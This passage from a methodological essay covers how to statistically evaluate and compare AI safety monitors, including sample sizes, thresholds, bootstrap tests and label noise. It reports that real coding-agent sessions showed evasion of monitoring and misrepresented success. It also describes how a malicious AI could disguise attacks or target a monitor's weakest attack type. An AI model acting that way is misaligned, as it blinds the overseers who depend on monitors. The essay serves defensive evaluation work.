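| Huang and colleagues, SkillsBench: PrefixGuard or PCA | Precision-recall area: PrefixGuard, 0.591 to 0.246 | Catch rate at the 10% limit: PCA, 100% to 74.1% | Yes, clearly |
| Huang and colleagues, WebArena: PrefixGuard or PCA | Precision-recall area: PrefixGuard, 0.836 to 0.440 | Catch rate at the 10% limit: PrefixGuard, 51.4% to 40.5% | No |
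| Zhang and colleagues: false claims or all deception | AUROC: false claims, 0.979 to 0.943 | Catch rate at 1% false alarms: false claims, 18.9% to 17.9% | No |

Pramod and colleagues found that the monitor with the highest AUROC had the worst timing. When Kramár and colleagues penalized misses, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from eighth place to first.

Some of these changes are too small to matter. In Gao's first comparison, the 95% interval for the difference in catch rate runs from 15 points in favour of text to 17 points in favour of activations. The clearest reversal is PrefixGuard against PCA on SkillsBench, with a gap of 26 points on a test set containing 794 failed runs. Those two methods work in very different ways, as do probes and prompted language models. Monitors of different kinds are more likely to have ROC curves that cross, so evaluators should be especially reluctant to compare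 them by a single summary number.

### No ranking by log loss

A brief search turned up no study that ranks AI monitors by log loss on rare attacks. A longer one might find some.

Log loss is common in training, however. Huang and colleagues train PrefixGuard by minimising it, but they choose between versions by the area under the precision-recall curve and report no log loss on the test set. Studies that do report a proper score, such as the ProbGuard paper and Hossain and colleagues' work on recalibration, use the Brier score, and their test sets are not made up of rare attacks.

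The argument for log loss therefore rests on mathematics and invented examples, and nobody seems to have measured how often confident misses would change the ranking of real monitors. Gao's audit recomputes its results from stored scores, so a researcher with those files could measure this without running the agents again. The researcher would first have to calibrate the scores as probabilities on separate data. With only 38 positive cases for hijacked agents, two or three confident misses could still decide the result.

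### Evidence from anomaly detection

Researchers who look for intruders in computer networks have long faced the problem of rare attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. A detector that catches all 20 and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 will still raise about 10 false alarms a day, so about a third of its alarms will be wrong. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% will be wrong. This calculation is about precision and doesn't change which of two detectors ranks first.

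In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot ...*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated classifiers on data with 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative cases, a base rate of 9%. Two of the classifiers had about the same AUROC, but one ranked many more positives at the very top, and its precision-recall curve was clearly better. That classifier is the better choice when false alarms do a lot of harm or only a few cases can be reviewed.

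Metrics can agree, especially when positive cases are common. Li trained five models to predict which of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. About 45% did. Gradient boosting and a random forest took the top two places on every metric that combined both kinds of error. Rankings differed greatly only on metrics for one kind of error. Because gradient boosting flagged more people at the threshold of 0.5, it ranked first by catch rate but fifth of six by false-alarm rate, ahead only of random guessing.

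### A metric that rewards separation

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing that an input, usually an image, is unlike anything in a model's training data. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that the usual metrics ignore how far apart a detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are. They simulated two detectors. The second had a higher AUROC (99.0% against 98.5%) and a lower false-alarm rate when each caught 95% of unfamiliar images (4.0% against 7.2%). But the first had a wider gap between the two groups of scores, so small errors in its threshold would matter less.

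The paper proposes a metric that reverses this ranking. It averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at every threshold from 0 to 1, and lower values are better. The first detector gets 20.9% and the second 27.1%. In another simulated pair, both detectors have a perfect AUROC, but one gets 5.2% on the proposed metric and the other 42.7%.

This metric has a serious flaw for anyone who wants probabilities. The false-alarm rate averaged over all thresholds equals the average score of harmless cases, and the averaged miss rate equals one minus the average score of attacks. The metric is therefore

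½ × (average harmless score + 1 − average attack score).

On a test set with equal numbers of each class, the metric from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues is the average absolute difference between score and outcome. This metric is improper, and a developer would get a better result by creating confident misses. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that it may conflict with calibration and that it counts misses and false alarms equally.

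Their criticism of how researchers choose thresholds is more useful. Many studies use a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, although a deployed detector needs one threshold for all its inputs. They recommend setting the threshold on familiar images or a separate validation set, then keeping it fixed for all tests. Gao's audit follows much the same principle.

They also found that papers disagree about which class is positive. Some count unfamiliar images as positive and others count familiar ones, so "false positive rate at 95%" can mean different things in different papers. Evaluators of AI monitors can avoid this ambiguity by stating that attacks are the positive class.

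### What carries over to AI monitors

The arithmetic of base rates and ROC curves carries over completely, but the measured catch rates are much less portable.

An AI agent that is stealing data could choose commands that resemble ordinary work, whereas photographs from an unfamiliar dataset aren't disguised to look familiar. The agent's attack might then score no higher than a typical harmless action. Suppose a monitor separates attacks perfectly until a fifth of them become indistinguishable from harmless actions. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.9, which many readers would still consider excellent. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, it misses nearly all the disguised attacks, so its catch rate falls from 100% to about 80%. If the monitor gives ordinary-looking actions a score of 0.0001, it misses these attacks with high confidence, and a test on undisguised anomalies would rarely reveal such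 errors.

Network intruders and fraudsters try to avoid notice, so evidence from those fields should transfer better to AI monitors than evidence from images. Undisguised anomalies are a reasonable model for accidents, such as the deletion of the wrong branches in Claude Code.

Even on failures that nobody tried to hide, one anomaly detector's results are a poor guide to another's. Huang and colleagues tested three detectors that learned only from successful runs on such failures. At the 10% limit on false alarms, PCA caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, while LogBERT, a language model trained on logs, caught only 8% to 15% across all four. LogBERT's false-alarm rates were 6% to 10%, so it was barely better than raising alarms at random. An evaluator should therefore test each monitor on the kinds of attack it will face, and report results for accidental failures and disguised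 attacks separately.

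## How many attacks and harmless cases a comparison needs

Reporting accidental failures and disguised attacks separately leaves fewer cases in each group, and many tests of monitors are already small. Gao's test of hijacked agents had 38 positive cases, and which monitor caught more depended on two of them. An evaluator needs more harmless cases to verify a lower false-alarm rate, and more attacks to measure the catch rate more precisely.

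### The smallest number of harmless cases

If a monitor's true false-alarm rate is α, the chance that m independent harmless cases all stay silent is (1 − α)^m. An evaluator who sees no false alarms can rule out a rate above α with confidence 1 − δ only if this chance is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The same minimum applies if the evaluator uses the harmless cases to choose the threshold. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only above the highest of the m harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate can then exceed α only if none of the m scores falls in the top fraction α of the harmless-score distribution, which again has probability (1 − α)^m.

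| False-alarm limit | Cases needed for 95% confidence | Cases needed to meet the limit on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

Few of the test sets used for AI monitors have enough harmless cases for 0.1%, the lowest of the reporting points that *PSA* proposed.

The last column gives the weaker of two guarantees that Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over all the sets of harmless cases an evaluator might draw, but a threshold based on any one set may have a rate well above the limit. With 19 cases and a 5% limit, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 38%. In tests on maths solutions, the weaker guarantee allowed less strict thresholds, which caught more wrong answers. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stronger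 guarantee where a single violation would be serious and there are enough cases. An operator who keeps one threshold for months probably wants the stronger guarantee too, because they won't be drawing new cases and resetting the threshold, which would average out a bad draw.

### Choosing the threshold from ranked scores

Setting the threshold at the highest harmless score is stricter than necessary. With 59 harmless cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would average only 1.7%, and the monitor would miss attacks that a lower threshold could catch. With more harmless cases, the evaluator can set the threshold at one of the lower harmless scores and still meet the limit.

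Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only above the r-th highest of m harmless scores. The true rate exceeds α only if fewer than r of the cases came from the top α of the distribution. The number that did follows a binomial distribution, so the evaluator picks the largest r for which

Σ (k = 0 to r − 1) C(m, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(m − k) ≤ δ.

Statisticians call the r-th highest score an order statistic, and this is the rule that Gao applied. It works whatever the distribution of scores looks like. Ties make the threshold stricter than necessary but don't break the guarantee, provided that a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the rule gives:

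| Harmless cases | Threshold | Average true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 1.7% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% |

A lower limit on false alarms requires a proportionally larger safety margin. With a 1% limit and 1,000 harmless cases, an evaluator can allow only four false alarms, rather than ten, to be 95% confident that the monitor's true rate is within the limit.

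### Many steps from one task

Both formulas assume independent cases. Suppose that one task in 20 uses an unusual but harmless command, and that the monitor flags every step of those tasks and no others. The true false-alarm rate is then 5% per step. An evaluator who runs ten tasks of 30 steps each has 300 harmless steps, which would be enough to certify a 1% limit if the steps were independent. But there is a 60% chance that none of the ten tasks uses the command and the evaluator sees no false alarms. Because the steps within a task are either all flagged or all not flagged, the test has only ten independent cases, and ten cases without a false alarm rule out only rates above about 26%.

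The loss can be large. Gao's web benchmark produced 2,237 scored steps from 173 test runs, but its harmless cases came from only 28 task templates, one fewer than the minimum needed to test a 10% limit on false alarms.

When steps within a task are only partly alike, a rough correction is to divide the total number of steps by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of steps per task and ρ is the correlation between alarms in the same task. With 30 steps per task and a correlation of 0.2, 300 steps count as about 44 independent steps. This is good enough for an error bar on a false-alarm rate, but not for certifying that the rate is below a limit, because ρ is a guess when alarms are rare.

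### How precisely attacks measure a catch rate

For a catch rate p measured on n independent attacks, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A catch rate of 80% on 100 attacks has a margin of error of about 8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many attacks, so 400 attacks give about 4 points and 1,600 give about 2. The 17% miss rate of Claude Code's monitor, measured on 52 dangerous actions, is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%.

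This formula fails when the counts are very small. For 2 attacks caught out of 38, it gives a range that extends below zero, while the exact interval Gao reports is 0.6% to 17.8%. At the looser false-alarm limit, the text monitor caught 22 of the 38 attacks (exact interval 41% to 74%) and the activation monitor caught 20 (36% to 69%).

If a monitor misses none of n attacks, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. A monitor with a miss rate of x would catch all n attacks with probability (1 − x)^n, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 3/n. The miss rate could therefore still be about 3% after a perfect result on 100 attacks, or almost 10% after a perfect result on 30. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks takes 299 attacks with no misses, 473 with one or 628 with two.

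The threshold is a second source of error in the catch rate at a false-alarm limit. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the catch rate at a single limit as too sensitive to noise and instead uses the area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, plotted on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over this range reduces the noise, but one harmless score can still carry a lot of weight. With 1,000 harmless cases, the second-highest harmless score alone sets the catch rate for every limit from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is 15% of the average. More harmless cases would reduce this error, but not the error from having few attacks.

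### Log loss in small samples

If one of 100 attacks gets a score of 0.000001, it adds 0.138 (13.8/100) to the average log loss on attacks, but only 0.01 to the average Brier penalty or the miss rate.

Whether the test set happens to contain such an attack can decide a comparison. As an invented example, a sharp monitor gives 0.9 to 99% of all attacks and 0.000001 to the other 1%, while a steady monitor gives every attack 0.85. Over all attacks the steady monitor has the lower average log loss, 0.163 against 0.242. In a test with 100 attacks, the results for the sharp monitor would be:

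| Confident misses in the test | Chance | Sharp monitor's average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.105 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.242 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.380 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.517 or more |

So the test ranks the wrong monitor first 37% of the time. With 1,000 attacks this would happen only about 3% of the time.

When a test contains no confident miss, every attack has the same penalty, so ordinary error bars shrink to zero and don't reflect the risk of unseen misses. The 3/n rule gives a more realistic limit. If an evaluator clips scores at ε, unseen confident misses could raise the true average penalty by up to about 3/n × (−ln ε), or 0.28 with 100 attacks and an ε of 0.0001. That is more than the whole measured loss of either monitor. An evaluator who cares about confident misses should also count them and report an interval for that count. If 1 of 100 attacks is a confident miss, the true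 share could be as high as about 5%.

### Comparing two monitors on the same cases

Testing two monitors on the same attacks makes the comparison more precise, because they catch many of the same ones. Suppose one monitor catches 80 of 100 attacks and another catches 74. If each were tested on a different set of 100 attacks, the margin of error on the 6-point difference would be about 12 points. If both were tested on the same set, and 8 attacks were caught only by the first and 2 only by the second, the margin would be about 6 points, because the 90 attacks on which they agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty.

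The paired bootstrap extends this idea to any metric:

1. Group the cases by task, so that everything from one task stays together.
2. Draw tasks at random with replacement until the sample has as many tasks as the original test.
3. Compute the metric for both monitors on that sample and record the difference. If the evaluator set thresholds on the same harmless cases, reset them each time.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

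Gao used 5,000 repetitions. On high-stakes inputs, the combined monitor's catch rate was 26 percentage points higher than the text monitor's at the 5% limit, with an interval from 15 to 43 points. At the 10% limit, the gain was 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 22. The gain at the 5% limit is solid, but the interval at the 10% limit includes zero, so there may be no gain there.

A bootstrap can only resample the cases in the test set. On the hijacked agents, Gao's text and combined monitors made identical decisions on all 38 positive cases at the 10% limit, so the bootstrap interval for their difference ran from zero to zero. By the same reasoning as for a perfect catch rate, the monitors could still disagree on up to 7.6% of attacks. The bootstrap also can't reveal confident misses that are absent from the test set.

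Resampling the wrong unit is a worse problem because it produces false findings. Jha asked whether two monitors catch more together when they come from different families of pretrained models. An earlier version of the analysis treated 1,938 comparisons as independent and found that mixed pairs did slightly worse, with an interval that excluded zero. But the comparisons all reused the same 24 monitors. When Jha instead shuffled the family labels among the monitors, a difference that large appeared in 13% of the shuffles. Jha had also found that monitors from the same family agree with each other more often, but this result was significant with 22 monitors (p = 0.037) and not with 24 (p = 0.18). Drawing conclusions about kinds of monitor therefore requires many monitors, even when there are many test cases.

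Comparing more monitors also produces more differences that are due to chance. Twenty-four monitors form 276 pairs, and if all 24 were equally good, about 14 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

### When to declare a tie

Before the test, the evaluator should decide what difference between the monitors would be too small to matter, preferably based on the operator's costs. If the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin on either side of zero, the monitors are tied for practical purposes. If it lies wholly beyond the margin, one monitor is better by enough to matter. Any other result is inconclusive, so an interval that includes zero doesn't by itself establish a tie.

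The monitors that caught 80 and 74 of the same 100 attacks differ by 6 points, with an interval from about 0 to 12. If differences under 3 points don't matter, the test shows neither that one monitor is meaningfully better nor that the two are close enough to treat as equal. Narrowing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 410 attacks if the monitors kept disagreeing on 10% of them, or about 1,500 attacks per monitor if each were tested on a separate set. An operator who has to choose before running a larger test could reasonably take the monitor that is cheaper to run.

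### Extrapolating to very low false-alarm rates

Some operators want false-alarm rates far lower than their test sets can measure. In *Logit ROCs*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Staley, Bhatt and Stastny claim that a monitor's ROC curve is a straight line when both axes show log-odds. If so, an evaluator could fit the line where data are plentiful and extend it to lower false-alarm rates.

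The trouble is that other shapes can fit the same data. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 60% at a rate of 1%. A straight line in log-odds passes through both points. So does the binormal curve, the classical model, which assumes that the scores of attacks and of harmless cases each follow a normal distribution, possibly after rescaling. Below 1% they part ways:

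| False-alarm rate | Catch rate, straight line in log-odds | Catch rate, binormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.01% | 19% | 30% |
| 0.001% | 8% | 20% |

Sampling error adds to this. If the true catch rate at 1% were 55% or 65%, the straight line would give 28% or 47% at 0.1%.

Real curves may follow neither shape. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) found that a more flexible family fitted several real datasets substantially better than the binormal curve, partly because real curves often have straight edges. A vertical edge at the left means that some attacks score above every harmless case, so lowering the limit eventually stops reducing the catch rate. Conversely, if 0.3% of harmless runs were authorised security tests that scored higher than nearly all attacks, the catch rate would collapse at limits below 0.3%, yet a test with 300 harmless runs would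 have a 41% chance of including none of these security tests.

Gao cites *Logit ROCs* but refuses to extrapolate. If no observed harmless score can certify the false-alarm limit, the procedure sets no usable threshold, and Gao warns against counting the lack of false alarms as a success. This seems right for a threshold that will block real work. Harmless cases are usually easier to collect than attacks, and running the monitor on 3,000 more of them is better than relying on a fitted curve. Meanwhile, the operator can still send the highest-scoring runs to reviewers, because that doesn't require a certified false-alarm rate.

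A fitted curve is more useful for planning, such as deciding whether a monitor is worth testing at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The evaluator can check the curve by fitting it only to data at false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, then comparing its predictions with the catch rates measured just below 1%.

### Mislabelled cases

Evaluators usually gather thousands of harmless cases by taking ordinary traffic and assuming it is harmless. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success.

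If 2% of the supposedly harmless cases are really attacks, catch rates measured at low false-alarm limits are misleading. A perfect monitor would score every attack above every harmless case, but each alarm on a mislabelled attack would count as a false alarm. To stay within a 1% limit, the threshold would have to rise until it excluded half of the mislabelled attacks, which would also exclude about half of the labelled ones. The perfect monitor's measured catch rate would therefore be about 50%, or about 5% at a 0.1% limit. A monitor that cannot detect the kind of attack mislabelled as harmless could easily score higher.

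Only the errors near the top of the ranking cause this problem. With 10,000 harmless cases and a 0.1% limit, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. People can read those cases, relabel the real attacks and continue down the ranking until they have enough confirmed harmless cases to set the threshold. They should do this for every monitor in the comparison, without knowing which monitor flagged a case.

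Statistical methods can also estimate a ROC curve from imperfect labels, but they rely on their own assumptions. In simulations with 300 cases per group, *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) found that a method could underestimate the curve at low false-alarm rates if it assumed the wrong scale for the scores.

Labelling errors among the attacks limit the catch rate a monitor can appear to achieve. If 3% of the cases labelled as attacks are really harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 3% of attacks, and adding more cases from the same source won't lower that figure.

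### Test attacks are not a random sample

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling from one source of attacks. Davies (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that the measured miss rate of a monitor OpenAI had once used in production ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how the test attacks were produced. Five misses in 1,000 attacks would give a miss rate of 0.5% with an interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%, far below 20.8%.

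For accidents, a sensible average weights each type of failure by how often it happens. But a capable AI that meant to do harm could choose its type of attack, and would have reason to choose one the monitor handles badly. Suppose a test has five types with 100 attacks each. One monitor catches 95% of four types and 40% of the fifth, for an average of 84%. Another catches 80% of every type. If an AI deliberately picks the weak type in more than about 9% of attacks and spreads the rest evenly across all five types, the first monitor catches fewer attacks than the second.

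The average also depends on how many attacks of each type the evaluator includes, which is an arbitrary choice. Adding another 100 attacks of the fifth type would lower the first monitor's average to 77% and put the second one ahead, although neither monitor has changed. Evaluators should report the catch rate for each type, show the worst type beside the average, and set the average's weights in advance.

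A comparison of attack types should use the same harmless cases for every type. Jha did this in a second test, with 767 backdoored solutions by six language models and the same 600 honest solutions for all six, so differences between the six results came only from the attacks. But because the results share monitors and honest solutions, a pattern in all six is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations.

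Measuring a monitor's catch rate on its worst attack type takes more attacks than measuring its average, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually too low. If a monitor truly catches 80% of each of five types and the test has 20 attacks per type, the lowest measured rate will average about 70%. With 100 attacks per type, it will average about 75%. A monitor tested on more types will tend to have a lower minimum even if it is no worse, so a fair comparison tests both monitors on the same types. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in all five types at once needs 99% confidence in each, so catching all n attacks of one type rules out only miss rates above about 4.6/n, instead of 3/n. Log loss by type is even less reliable, since a single score of 0.000001 among 20 attacks adds 0.69 to the average. Before rejecting a monitor for its worst type, the evaluator should measure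 the catch rate again on new attacks of that type.
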